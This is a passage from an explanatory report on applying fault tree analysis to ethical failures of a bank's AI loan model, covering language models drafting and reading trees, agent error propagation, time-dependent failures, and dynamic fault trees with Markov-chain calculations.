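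The records must state whether each basic event and the top event occurred. For the loan tree, that means seven columns. The six basic events alone have 64 possible combinations, but the bank adds only one row a year. Even with more data, the program couldn't discover a cause that has no column.

### Language models as drafters

Language models can draft a tree from an ordinary description, so the bank wouldn't need a formal design model. Early attempts went badly. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes asking Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs two of its three components, A, B and C, to work. Such a system fails when A and B, A and C, or B and C fail. Copilot's tree looked plausible but left out the combination of B and C.

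Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of four systems and analysed each 15 to 20 times. One was a cabin air supply that needed both air conditioning packs, so losing either was a failure. GPT-4 kept joining the two losses with an AND gate, apparently because the description contained the word "both". Users typically made five to ten attempts to correct a tree, and it could still contain errors afterwards. Most people in the research group nevertheless preferred fixing a draft to starting from nothing. Clegg and colleagues warn that fixing a draft depends on knowing the system well enough to spot the mistakes.

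*FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni, 2024) shows how easily a draft fault tree can get worse. The researchers asked three chatbots for a tree of the possible failures of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Gemini gave a generic explanation and ChatGPT produced an unreadable picture. Perplexity did better, especially when asked for code that a drawing program could turn into a diagram. An early version of the tree had 17 basic events, any of which could cause the failure by itself.

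The researchers then asked for proper gates and got code the drawing program couldn't read. They pasted seven error messages back into the chat until the diagram displayed correctly. By then it had only six basic events, and two AND gates that nobody had justified. A power supply fault now caused a hardware failure only if the laser had also degraded, and bad weather caused trouble only if there was also sunlight glare.

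This tree is evidence against Shetiya and colleagues' conclusion that the model understood AND and OR gates, because the model changed the logic while fixing error messages about the drawing. They accepted the final diagram, which looks more professional than the correct one. The abstract of the journal version, *Fault Tree Analysis Generation Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more cautious and includes the caveat that the work "does not solve the entire problem".

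Comparing minimal cut sets would have revealed the change. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) proposes this comparison for scoring drafts of nuclear fault trees against an expert's. Precision is the share of the draft's cut sets that are also in the expert's tree, and recall is the share of the expert's cut sets that are also in the draft. Copilot's answer has 100 percent precision and 67 percent recall. With the 17-event lidar tree as the reference, the final version has 50 percent precision and 12 percent recall.

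The same group, at Idaho National Laboratory, also has the language model fill in a structured list of functions, systems and components, with failure modes selected from a fixed vocabulary, instead of drawing the tree directly. An analyst corrects the list, and fixed rules then produce the gates, with an OR gate for parts that must all work and an AND gate for backups. If the list correctly records that the aircraft needs both air conditioning packs, the rules can't reproduce GPT-4's mistake. The group hasn't yet tested the method on real nuclear cases. The bank could use the structured list, but the scoring requires an expert's tree, and if the bank already had one, it wouldn't need the draft.

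### Language models as readers

Using a finished tree is a separate skill from drafting one. *JFTA-Bench* tests whether a language model can work through a fault tree with a user to find what has gone wrong. It has 3,130 test cases and 126 trees, which average 140 nodes each. The model receives the tree as structured text and asks about one fault at a time. A simulated user gives vague answers and, partway through, corrects an earlier one. A model passes only if it finds every fault.

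The main comparison used 372 of the cases, with these results:

| Model | All cases solved | Cases with 1–2 faults | Cases with 5 or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 57% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 34% | 25% |

For every model except Qwen, the most common errors were in planning, such as asking again about a fault that the user had already discussed. Misreading the structure of the tree accounted for only 7 to 16 percent of errors. The user's corrections greatly lowered the success rate. Without them, DeepSeek solved 59 percent of cases instead of 41.

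In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers gave the newer GPT-5.5 the basic faults and asked it to trace their paths through the tree, with no simulated user. It got every path right when the tree was text and none right when the tree was an image. DeepSeek traced 99 percent of the paths correctly from text. So these models could read a tree of this size as text, but had difficulty keeping track of a long conversation. Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores in the table probably understate what current models can do.

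The bank would benefit from storing its trees as text. The format in *JFTA-Bench* gives every event an identifier and uses links for repeated events, so L would have one entry no matter how many gates it fed.

The benchmark gives less information about ethical work. Experts wrote three of the trees, and language models drafted the other 123 for experts to correct, because companies keep their real fault trees confidential. Most of the scenarios are industrial. One, a recommender system that reinforces filter bubbles, comes close to an ethical failure, but the scores measure only whether a model can follow the tree, not whether the tree is any good.

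### Checking the trees

Automatic drafting transfers work from the people who build trees to the people who check them. A reviewer can check the 50-event tree without reading its 100,000 cut sets, by asking whether each event could cause the event above it by itself. Checking whether events under different OR gates share a cause is harder. The tree has 1,000 pairs of such events, and doubling the number of events under each gate would make it 4,000. A program can find two events with the same name, but it takes someone who knows the office to find a shared cause that nobody recorded, such as a staff shortage.

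Software can at least help reviewers decide where to look first. The program that Basgöze and colleagues tested calculates the Birnbaum index, the difference between the probability of the top event when a given basic event has occurred and when it has not. In the loan tree the index is 0.31 for L, 0.085 for M and 0.014 for R, so a reviewer with one afternoon should use it to check the age labels. The index depends on guessed probabilities, but these values are far enough apart that fairly large errors in the guesses would not change their order.

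The drafting tools need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a hazard analysis to AI-assisted safety tools and finds problems such as unlogged requests to the model, documents produced by different model versions without anyone noticing, and reports sent out with unresolved errors. At a bank that regenerates 24 trees every quarter, a reviewer could easily approve an old tree for a new model.

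Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, use a lane-keeping system to argue that the analyst should stay in charge and the language model should only suggest further causes for an existing tree. This also looks like the best role for language models in ethical analysis. A reviewer can judge suggestions one at a time and reject a bad one in a minute, but may not notice a bad gate in a finished draft. This role also addresses the danger of omitting causes. For example, a model might have suggested past prejudice among loan officers, which was missing from the loan tree.

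### Agreeing on the events

None of these tools settles what should count as an ethical failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that classical risk assessment assumes people can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor assumption for language models in open-ended use. Binary decision diagrams and component trees both take the events as given. A language model can propose new events, but people then have to accept, reword or reject each one.

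Wording the bank's fairness event required five choices. If the other top events need as many, 24 trees will require 120. A language model could draft all of them in a few minutes, but the bank would still have to defend each one to the people it affects. The two analysts in the recruitment study worked independently from the same diagrams, and even they agreed on fewer than half of the hazards. Staff from lending, law and customer service, and some of the applicants, would probably agree on fewer still.

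Drawing fewer trees is the only remedy that clearly helps with this burden. The bank could start with the two or three preventable failures that would do the most harm, agree on their wording with the people affected, and build their shared causes as components. It would then have to justify 10 or 15 choices instead of 120, and could add a tree when a decision depended on one.

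## What a standard fault tree loses about order and time

CSIRO also warns that "time can hardly be captured", and drawing fewer trees does not solve this problem. A bank might want to know how likely its top event is within five years, whether it matters that the monitor failed before the model drifted, or what happens when this year's rejections become next year's training data. It can answer the first question with an ordinary fault tree, but would have trouble answering the other two.

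### The exact limit

In a standard, or static, fault tree, each gate's output depends only on which events have occurred. Ruijters and Stoelinga define such a tree as a function that takes the set of basic events that have occurred and returns 1 if that set is enough to cause the top event and 0 if it isn't. In the loan tree, the set {F, M, R} (drift, monitor out of service, rejections approved unread) gives 1, and {F, M} gives 0.

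A set has no order, so {F, M, R} and {M, R, F} are the same input and must give the same output. A set also contains no dates or durations. By definition, the links between events may not form a circle, so no event can be among its own causes. The definition also requires that adding an event to a set never change the output from 1 to 0, so nothing that happens later can undo a failure.

| Aspect of time | Loan example | Result in a standard tree |
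|---|---|---|
| Order | The monitor fails before drift begins, or after | Same output |
| Duration | Drift lasts a week, or ten months | Same output |
| Delay | The bank corrects a rejection after 31 days, or after 300 | Same output |
| Feedback | Wrongful rejections become training data | No way to draw the loop |

A standard fault tree can still capture something useful about time through its probabilities. Schilling (2015), in *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis*, an engineering thesis written at the carmaker BMW, applies the ordinary gate formulas to the probability that each event has occurred by time t. At the bank, the monitor has a 0.05 chance of going out of service within a year, and drift has a 0.20 chance of beginning. If both rates stay the same for a second year and nobody repairs anything, the chances rise to 0.0975 and 0.36. An AND gate then gives 0.0351 for two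 years, compared with 0.0100 for one, so doubling the period makes the risk about three and a half times as large.

CSIRO's warning is therefore too strong about probability over a period, but right about sequence. The AND formula gives the chance that both events have happened by a certain date, but not which came first.

### When the monitor fails first

Suppose the loan model starts to drift in June. If the monitor is running, its next monthly check reveals the gap and staff retrain the model. If the monitor then breaks down in September, M and F have both occurred within the year, but older applicants are no worse off. If the monitor had broken down in March, nobody would have noticed the drift in June. So drift does harm only if the monitor failed first.

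To calculate how likely that order is, assume that M and F are independent, that each has a constant rate, and that a broken monitor stays broken for the rest of the year. With a constant rate λ, the chance that an event has occurred by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The rates that match the yearly probabilities are:

```
λM = −ln(1 − 0.05) = 0.0513 per year
λF = −ln(1 − 0.20) = 0.2231 per year
```

Schilling's formula for "A first, and then B" considers every moment at which B could occur, multiplies its probability density by the chance that A has already occurred, and adds up the results. For the bank, this gives:

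```
P(M, then F) = ∫₀¹ (1 − e^(−λM·t)) × λF·e^(−λF·t) dt
             = (1 − e^(−λF)) − λF/(λF + λM) × (1 − e^(−(λF + λM)))
             = 0.20 − 0.8131 × 0.24
             = 0.0049
```

A plain AND gate gives 0.0100, which includes a 0.0051 chance that the events happen in the harmless order. The standard tree therefore overstates this combination's chance of causing harm by a factor of about two. When two events are rare and have constant rates, the two orders are always about equally likely, because each event is almost equally likely to happen at any point in the year. If harm required three such events in one particular order, the AND gate would overstate the risk about sixfold.

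Correcting the error hardly changes the bank's overall figure, because most of the risk comes from missing age labels. If R is a habit that lasts all year and order matters only for drift, the probability of the top event falls from 0.0359 to 0.0347. Once the bank has fixed the missing labels, the correction is more noticeable, lowering the probability from 0.0047 to 0.0034.

Repairs make the standard tree even less accurate. If each monitor outage lasts one month, drift goes undetected only if it begins during that month, which has a probability of about 0.0008. Even then, the monitor detects the drift once it is working again. The AND gate still gives 0.0100, because M and F have both occurred.

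Ignoring order can make a system look safer than it is, as well as less safe, so an analyst can't treat the errors as a margin of safety. Walker (2009) shows this in *Pandora* with a machine that has two spares. Component A does the work. If its output stops, a sensor switches on B, and if B's output stops, another sensor switches on C. In an ordinary fault tree, as long as the sensors work, the machine fails only if all three components fail.

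If B breaks while still on standby, the sensor on A will switch to B when A fails, but B will produce nothing. The sensor on B reacts only when output stops, and B's output never started, so C stays off. Two failures in this order stop the machine even though C still works. The same tree also overstates the risk from the sensor on A, because that sensor's failure does no harm if it happens after the switch to B.

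A bank could create the same problem with its staffing plans. It might appoint a deputy to take over if the reviewer leaves, and arrange for an outside firm to step in when the deputy's monthly reports stop. If the deputy resigns before the reviewer leaves, the reports never start, so nobody sees them stop and calls the firm.

### Ethical harms that depend on time

Published work on fault trees deals mostly with the order in which parts break. In ethics, the order of people's actions can decide whether there was a failure. Suppose the bank trains its model on applicants' current-account records and asks their permission six months later, which most of them give. The analyst has drawn an AND gate with two inputs, "the bank uses the records" and "the applicant has not given permission". For an applicant who agreed, the gate's output at the end of the year is 0. But the bank used the records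 before the applicant had a chance to refuse, so an analyst who ignores order misses the ethical failure.

Late redress is a different problem. The bank's 30-day limit for corrections is too long for someone buying a house at auction and needlessly strict for someone replacing an existing loan. The analyst also can't add redress as a later event that cancels part of the harm, because no event in a standard tree can turn a failure back into a success. The tree can include only the failure to correct a decision in time.

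A steady gap of four points never triggers the top event, but the wrongful rejections accumulate. If 1,600 qualified older people apply each year, the bank wrongly rejects 64 more of them than it would at the younger applicants' rate, or 320 more over five years. The analyst could add an event about the whole history, such as "more than 100 extra rejections since release", which would occur in the second year. The bank would then have to keep a running count that includes rejections by versions of the model it has since replaced.

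Schilling separates slow changes, such as ageing and learning, from the fast sequence of events in an incident. A standard tree handles slow changes better, since the analyst can update the probabilities of the basic events every year. But someone has to reopen the tree to do this, and CSIRO's *RAI Risk Assessment*, a catalogue page on assessing the risks of responsible AI, warns that organisations often do such assessments only once.

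### When the model learns from its own decisions

A wrongful rejection can also contribute to later ones. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) describes a general loop in which a model turns data into a decision, the decision affects an outcome, and the outcome may become data for a later model. If the bank retrains its model on its past decisions, the qualified pensioners it rejected become training examples of applicants to reject.

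To draw this loop, the analyst would have to put "model wrongly rejects too many older applicants" beneath itself, which is impossible in a fault tree by definition. NASA's handbook includes guidance on cutting feedback loops to fit them into a tree. Bayesian networks helped with events that share a cause, but Lam points out that causal Bayesian networks can't contain loops either. Lam turns instead to system dynamics, which models how quantities affect one another over time. STPA, a safety method for finding unsafe control actions, also includes feedback.

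How much the missing loop matters depends on how strongly one cycle affects the next. Suppose the bank retrains the model regularly. After a clean cycle, the next version has a 0.1 chance of being biased. After a biased cycle, the chance is 0.5. These figures are invented, and the first cycle counts as following a clean one. The chance of two biased cycles in a row is:

```
Cycle 1 biased:                 0.10
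Cycle 2 biased:                 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.14

Both, if cycles are independent: 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.014
Both, with feedback:             0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05
```

An analyst who enters the two cycles as independent events under an AND gate gets less than a third of the true probability, even though the figure for each cycle is correct. The error grows with every added cycle. Three biased cycles in a row have a probability of 0.025, but assuming independence gives 0.0022, about an eleventh of the true value.

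The standard tree overstated the risk in the example with drift and the monitor, but here it understates the risk of a harm that is probably worse, since bias that continues from one version to the next affects more people and is harder to trace. The bank therefore can't assume that a standard tree will overstate the risk whenever it is wrong.

### How far an AI agent's errors travel

The loop is much tighter in an AI agent, where a language model carries out a task by repeatedly taking an action, observing the result and choosing the next action. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe agents as feedback loops that can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. In one of their examples, a bank's loan-approval agent might make hundreds of calls to other programs to process an application with many documents. They warn that if an agent misunderstands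 an instruction at the start, nobody may notice until it is stuck in an endless loop.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured the delay between an agent's error and its first visible sign. They studied 1,794 attempts by coding agents at command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. For each failed run, two people checked and corrected notes drafted by a language model and marked three points: the error that decided the outcome, the step after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions of these points were about steps 7, 12 and 16. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step.

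In one of these runs, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked, built the whole site in the wrong folder, and discovered the mistake only at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

In 15 percent of the failed runs, the agent mostly kept trying the same approach after the point of no return, and these runs accounted for 29 percent of all the steps wasted in this way. In another 24 percent, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem. Zhao and colleagues began collecting the runs in May 2025, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since surpassed these, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current agents, and the delays may have changed too.

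Teams of agents show a similar pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs where they could compare positions, the median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on that evidence.

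Wang and colleagues found repeated steps in 33 runs. Typically, an agent noticed that it was going in circles and made a new plan, but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the loop returned in another form. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. A language model did all the annotation, and no human checked its reliability. In 59 percent of the 88 runs, the starting point it identified was within one step of the error that people had marked as decisive. People had been asked a slightly different question, so some disagreement is unsurprising, but the exact percentages are still uncertain.

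Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, provide some evidence that loops need separate treatment. Their program looks for the decisive error in a failed run by tracing how errors pass from step to step and by searching for loops in which agents make no progress. They tested it on 184 logs from the same collection as Wang's 88 runs. On 126 of the logs, it found the exact step 50 percent of the time, but only 33 percent of the time without the loop search. On the other 58, removing the loop search reduced accuracy only from 33 to 31 percent. Part of the larger drop may have occurred because removing the search also left the program with fewer candidate steps to choose from.

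A fault tree can record some of this. "Agent acts on a false belief" and "no agent uses the evidence against it" fit naturally under an AND gate, and a team could see from the cut set that it should add an independent check. But the tree would not show where to put the check. Checks at step 8 and step 20 would be the same input to the same gate, even though in a run where the point of no return is step 12, only the check at step 8 could save the task.

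The tree also represents the loop poorly. An analyst could enter "agent repeats a failed approach until time runs out" as one basic event, but that records the outcome and omits the false belief that keeps the loop going. Entering each new plan as a separate safeguard would be worse, because plans based on the same false belief fail together.

### Workarounds inside a standard tree

The simplest remedy is to write the order into an event. For consent, the event becomes "the bank uses the records before the applicant gives permission". A later letter cannot make this event untrue, and the bank can check it by comparing two dates. This remedy is enough for a team that needs only the cut sets.

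For drift, the analyst can replace "monitor out of service" with "monitor already out of service when drift begins". If drift occurs, the probability of this event is 0.0049 / 0.20, or about 0.024. Combining the event with drift through an AND gate then gives the correct probability of 0.0049. But the analyst has to work out the 0.024 with the integral first, because it can't be calculated from the tree.

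The new wording also gives the same monitor a second name. The original event M still belongs with thin training data and features that stand in for age, because those flaws are present from the first day, so the tree now contains two differently named events that depend on each other.

Some analysts draw an INHIBIT gate, which has a condition written beside it, such as "monitor already out". According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, this gate works exactly like an AND gate with two inputs, so it helps the reader but doesn't change the calculation. Similarly, the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* included a gate for events in a stated order but, as Schilling notes, calculated its probability as a plain AND. Rewording also becomes impractical when many orders matter, since four events can occur in 24 orders and five in 120. Dynamic fault trees, which have gates that represent order, are meant for such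 cases.

Another workaround is to draw one tree for each phase. Engineers do this for phased missions such as flights, where the system has to do different things at different stages and failure in any phase makes the whole mission fail (Vyzaite, 2007). The bank could draw separate trees for collecting data, training the model, making decisions and handling complaints. Consent would belong in the tree for collecting data, where the top event would be that records enter the training set without permission. That phase ends before the bank sends its letter, so the letter can't affect that tree's result.

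Phases work less well when the events whose order matters happen in the same phase. Suppose the analyst splits the year into halves to estimate the probability that the monitor fails before drift begins. The chance that the monitor fails in the first half and drift begins in the second is 0.0024. The chance that both happen in the same half, in an unknown order, is 0.0050. So the true probability could be anywhere from 0.0024 to 0.0074.

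Using twelve monthly phases narrows the range to between 0.0044 and 0.0053. But M and F then become 24 basic events, with 66 pairs in which the monitor fails in an earlier month than F occurs and 12 in which both events fall in the same month. The monthly events also aren't independent, because a monitor that first fails in March can't first fail in May. The ordinary formulas give the wrong answer unless the analyst allows for this.

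Conditions that last from one phase to the next cause similar trouble. A monitor that breaks down during training may still be broken when lending starts. If each tree has its own monitor event with its own probability, the analyst treats one long outage as two unrelated ones.

The bank can cut the retraining loop in much the same way, by giving each cycle its own events. The second version of the model is biased if a new bias arises, or if the first version was biased and retraining passes the bias on. If a new bias has a probability of 0.1, and retraining passes on an old one with a probability of 4/9, the chance of bias after a biased cycle is 1 − 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, as before. The standard tree now gives the correct probability of two biased cycles in a row, 0.05.

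Each cycle, though, adds two basic events to the tree and doubles the number of minimal cut sets for an unbroken run of bias. If the bank retrains every quarter for three years, the tree has 23 basic events and 2,048 minimal cut sets. The analyst also has to decide in advance how many cycles to include, which is reasonable for a bank with a retraining schedule but much harder for an agent. Wang et al. describe an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then waited 81 turns for the reply.

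## Fault trees that represent order

A dynamic fault tree has gates whose output depends on the order of events, so the analyst doesn't have to write the order into the events or draw a separate tree for each month. Engineers could already analyse systems where order matters with a Markov chain, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. But drawing a Markov chain by hand is tedious, and it's easy to make mistakes in all but the simplest systems. In *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1992) described four extra gates for fault trees and used a program from NASA and Duke University to turn each tree into a Markov chain automatically. Their examples were computers designed to keep working after parts fail, including one for a fighter aircraft.

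### The four gates

Suppose that when the bank's loan model goes offline, handover software sends new applications to an underwriter, who decides them by hand. If nobody receives the applications, some applicants miss the deadline for buying a house.

A priority-AND gate fires only if both inputs occur and the left one occurs before the right one. Here the left input is "handover software fails" and the right input is "model goes offline". If they occur in that order, nothing sends the applications to the underwriter. If the model goes offline first, the underwriter takes over before the handover software fails, so the later failure does no harm. The same gate can represent a monitor that fails before drift begins. An analyst can put three events in order by feeding one priority-AND gate into another.

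A functional-dependency gate has a trigger and one or more dependent events, which all occur as soon as the trigger does. If the model, the monitor and the underwriter all need the same login service, a failure of that service is the trigger that stops all three. The analyst could get the same result with only AND and OR gates by repeating the trigger beside each dependent event, as the loan tree does with missing age labels.

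Dugan and colleagues used this gate to compare designs for a computer with 16 processors attached to four network units. Twelve processors worked in groups of three, and four were spares. One design kept all the spares on one network unit, while another put one spare on each unit. The second design was at least five times as likely to fail on a ten-hour mission, because each spare could replace only a processor on its own unit. Losing two units could therefore disable two members of the same group and leave no replacement for either.

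A spare gate has a main component and one or more replacements, and it fires when all of them have failed. The 1992 version is for cold spares, which cannot fail while they wait. A hot spare is as likely to fail while waiting as in use, and a warm spare can fail while waiting but is less likely to than in use. Suppose the loan model and the underwriter each have a 0.20 chance of failing during a year of use. An AND gate gives a 0.040 chance that both fail within the year. If the underwriter is a cold spare for the model and the handover always works, the chance is 0.021.

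Unlike any of these spares, a human fallback may become more likely to fail by waiting than by working regularly. An underwriter who hasn't decided an application by hand for a year, for example, may be out of practice. The analyst would then need to assign a higher failure rate to waiting than to working. One underwriter may also be the fallback for both the loan model and a fraud model. Spare gates can represent this by sending the underwriter to whichever model fails first.

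A sequence-enforcing gate allows its inputs to occur only in a stated order, whereas a priority-AND gate allows any order and checks which one happened. For example, if the gap between older and younger applicants widens gradually, it must pass three points before it passes five. The Markov chain then leaves out every history in which the gap passes five points first. If the analyst is wrong about the order, the analysis will omit accidents that could happen. A sudden change of model could take the gap from two points to six, so the gate is suitable only if the bank has ruled out such a jump.

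### From a gate to a Markov chain

To turn the handover example into a Markov chain, assume that the handover software fails at a rate of 0.1 a year and the model goes offline at a rate of 0.5 a year. Both rates are invented, and nobody repairs anything during the year. The chain needs four states:

| State | What has happened | Possible moves | Probability after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing has failed | To 2 at rate 0.1, to 3 at rate 0.5 | 0.5488 |
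| 2 | The handover software has failed | To 4 at rate 0.5 | 0.0577 |
| 3 | The model went offline first | None | 0.3760 |
| 4 | The handover software failed, then the model went offline | None | 0.0175 |

The gate fires in state 4. In state 3, the handover software can still fail, but that can no longer make the gate fire. State 3 therefore has no exit, and the chain doesn't need a fifth state for the two failures occurring in the harmless order.

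The probabilities come from following the flow between states. State 1 loses probability at a total rate of 0.6. State 2 gains from state 1 and loses to state 4, and the amount that has reached state 4 by the end of the year is the answer:

```
p1(t) = e^(−0.6t)
p2(t) = e^(−0.5t) − e^(−0.6t)
p4(1) = ∫₀¹ 0.5 × p2(t) dt = 0.0175
```

An ordinary AND gate would give 0.0374, because it also counts years in which the model went offline first.

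A Markov chain can include repairs as well as order. Suppose the bank notices when the handover software fails and takes a month on average to fix it. The analyst adds a move from state 2 back to state 1 at a rate of 12 a year, and the probability that the gate fires falls to 0.0029. In a standard tree, the analyst can allow for repairs by adjusting the probability of each basic event, but an AND gate would still fire whichever failure came first. Some software for dynamic fault trees can't include repairs, though. Dugan and colleagues assumed no repairs during use, and the program that Basgöze and colleagues tested also leaves them out.

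### The cost of remembering order

A standard tree with ten basic events has 1,024 possible inputs, since each event has either occurred or not. If order matters, the ten events have 9,864,101 possible histories, which is the number of ways to choose any number of the events and arrange them in order. The six events in the loan tree have 64 inputs and 1,957 histories. Twenty events have about a million inputs and more than six billion billion histories. Engineers call this growth state-space explosion. Some histories can share a state, as in the handover example, but a program that merges too few of them soon runs out of memory or time.

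Dugan and colleagues limited the growth in the number of states by ending the chain after a few failures. For the 16-processor computer with cold spares, a chain that stopped after two failures had 225 states and took 99 seconds to build and solve. Its upper bound on the chance of failure was five times its lower bound. Stopping after three failures brought the bounds within 1 percent of each other, but the chain had 2,301 states and took 5,055 seconds. Modern computers are far faster, but the number of states still grows as quickly.

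This shortcut suits short missions with reliable parts, where three failures are very unlikely. It suits the bank less well because, with the yearly probabilities in the loan example, three or more of the six events would occur in 2.8 percent of years. If the bank stopped after two events, the risk it ignored could be almost as large as the 3.6 percent risk it was trying to calculate.

### Making the chain smaller

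A better approach is to use a Markov chain only where order matters. The program finds the modules that contain dynamic gates, solves each as a chain, and replaces it with a basic event with the resulting probability. It then calculates the rest with a binary decision diagram, as it would for a standard tree. In a larger tree for the bank, the handover example could become one basic event with a probability of 0.0175.

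Basgöze and colleagues tested this on 124 dynamic trees, the largest of which had more than 1,500 basic events. Their program solved nearly all of them within a second and was several orders of magnitude faster than converting each whole tree into a Markov chain. On one group of 40 trees, it took less than 0.1 seconds, compared with up to 100 seconds for an earlier version that could use only modules directly below the top event. The researchers made these 40 trees by replacing one basic event in an ordinary tree with a small dynamic module, which is an ideal case for the method. They acknowledge that the method helps much less when the dynamic modules are large.

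The loan tree would not benefit. Drift is in the model branch and the broken monitor is in another, so the smallest module that contains both is the whole tree. This hardly matters with six events, but the same arrangement could be a serious problem in a tree with hundreds.

The analyst can also simplify the tree before making a chain. Junges, Guck and colleagues developed a way for software to do this by rewriting dynamic trees. According to *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, a web page that summarises this research, rewriting makes the analysis at least ten times faster. In the loan tree, for example, D, P and F all feed one OR gate and nothing else. If their rates are constant and their order doesn't matter, one event with the sum of their rates can replace them. This leaves four events instead of six and cuts the number of histories from 1,957 to 65.

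Model checking, in which a program explores the states a system can reach, can also reduce the computation. Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016), in *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, reduce the number of states by using symmetries and ignoring failures that no longer matter. If ten identical sensors all have to fail, the program only needs to count the failures, which takes 11 states. Once the bank has no age labels, the program can ignore whether the monitor breaks down or the reviewer stops reading the files. Reductions of this kind have made the analysis of benchmark trees more than a hundred times faster. Katoen and Stoelinga report that a combination of such techniques can analyse large dynamic trees in minutes.

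### Small models for dependent events

Researchers at the University of Nottingham have a remedy for related events that are far apart in the tree. Andrews and Tolo, in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*, keep the ordinary fault tree and build a separate small model for each group of events that depend on one another. The method works like this:

1. The analyst lists the groups of dependent events, wherever they are in the tree.
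2. For each group, the program builds a model that contains only those events.
3. The model gives a probability for every combination of events in the group.
4. The program turns the fault tree into a binary decision diagram and calculates each path to the top event. Where a path includes dependent events, it uses their combined probability instead of multiplying their separate ones.

The small model can be a Markov chain or a Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between states while a computer simulates the system many times. It is slower than a Markov chain but doesn't need constant rates, so it could represent drift that becomes more likely the longer the bank goes without retraining its model.

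Suppose two reviewers share the rejected applications, and each starts approving rejections unread at a rate of 0.2 a year. If they are independent, the chance that both do so within a year is 0.033. But if one stops reading, the other has to check everything, which might raise that person's rate to 1 a year. A three-state chain then gives a probability of 0.128, nearly four times as high. Andrews and Tolo include a similar case in which two pumps share a load, and when one fails, the other's failure rate rises 250-fold.

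The method would also help an analyst who has redefined the monitor event for drift to include order but kept the original event elsewhere in the tree. The analyst can calculate the combined probabilities of drift and the two monitor events from a small model that includes only those three events.

*Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) extends the method to dependences between intermediate events and between whole trees. Suppose the bank has a second tree, for unfair interest rates, with the same probabilities as the loan tree, and the two trees share only the event that age labels are missing. Multiplying the two top-event probabilities gives 0.0013 for the chance of both failures in one year. The extended method calculates both trees with the labels present and again with them missing, then weights the results by the probability of each case. This gives 0.0100,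 almost eight times as much.

Neither paper reports how long the calculations take. Andrews and Tolo say that the method needs more computing than an ordinary analysis, and that data on dependencies are even harder to find than data on single failures. The method also leaves the minimal cut sets unchanged, so a team that uses only cut sets gains nothing from it.

Its main advantage for ethical work may be that people can still read the tree. Andrews (2022), in *Dependent and Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis*, warns that regulators find a Markov model of a whole system difficult to audit because it doesn't show causes the way a fault tree does. Retired applicants who wanted to challenge the bank's analysis would have at least as much difficulty with such a model.

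### Sequences without a state space

A Markov chain works well for calculating probabilities, but the bank has few reliable probabilities to put into it. The bank would learn more from a list of the sequences of events that cause harm. Schilling points out that software for dynamic trees usually produces either ordinary minimal cut sets, which don't show the order of events, or sets in which one item stands for an entire Markov model.

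Walker designed Pandora, a form of fault tree analysis with its own logic for time, to find such sequences directly. Its three gates for order are the priority-AND, the simultaneous-AND and the priority-OR. The simultaneous-AND gate fires only if its inputs occur at the same moment, as when one faulty update stops both the loan model and the handover software. The priority-OR gate fires if its left input occurs and its right input occurs later or never.

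The priority-OR gate is suited to modelling failures of consent. If its left input is "the bank uses the records" and its right input is "the applicant gives permission", the gate fires for applicants who gave permission too late and for those who never gave it. A priority-AND gate would miss those who never gave permission, because it needs both events to occur.

Pandora reduces a tree to minimal cut sequences, which are like minimal cut sets but include the order of events where it matters. If order matters only for drift and the monitor, the loan tree has these:

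```
D, L          D, M, R
P, L          P, M, R
F, L          M before F, with R
```

Only the last one differs from the ordinary cut sets. The bank can read the list without knowing any probabilities, and can see that this sequence excludes cases where the monitor breaks down after drift begins.

Finding the sequences requires new rules, because ordinary algebra can give wrong answers when order matters. With AND gates, "(A and B) or (A and C)" means the same as "A and (B or C)". Suppose A is a failure of the handover software, B is the loan model going offline and C is the fraud model going offline, and each AND is replaced with a priority-AND. The left-hand version fires if the handover software fails before at least one of the models goes offline. The right-hand version fires only if the software fails before both do, because an OR gate fires at its first input. If the loan model goes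 offline, then the handover software fails, then the fraud model goes offline, only the left-hand version fires. An analyst who simplified the left-hand version to the right-hand one would miss this failure. Schilling uses a similar pair of trees to criticise the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*, which had a priority-AND gate but no rules for deciding whether the two trees were equivalent.

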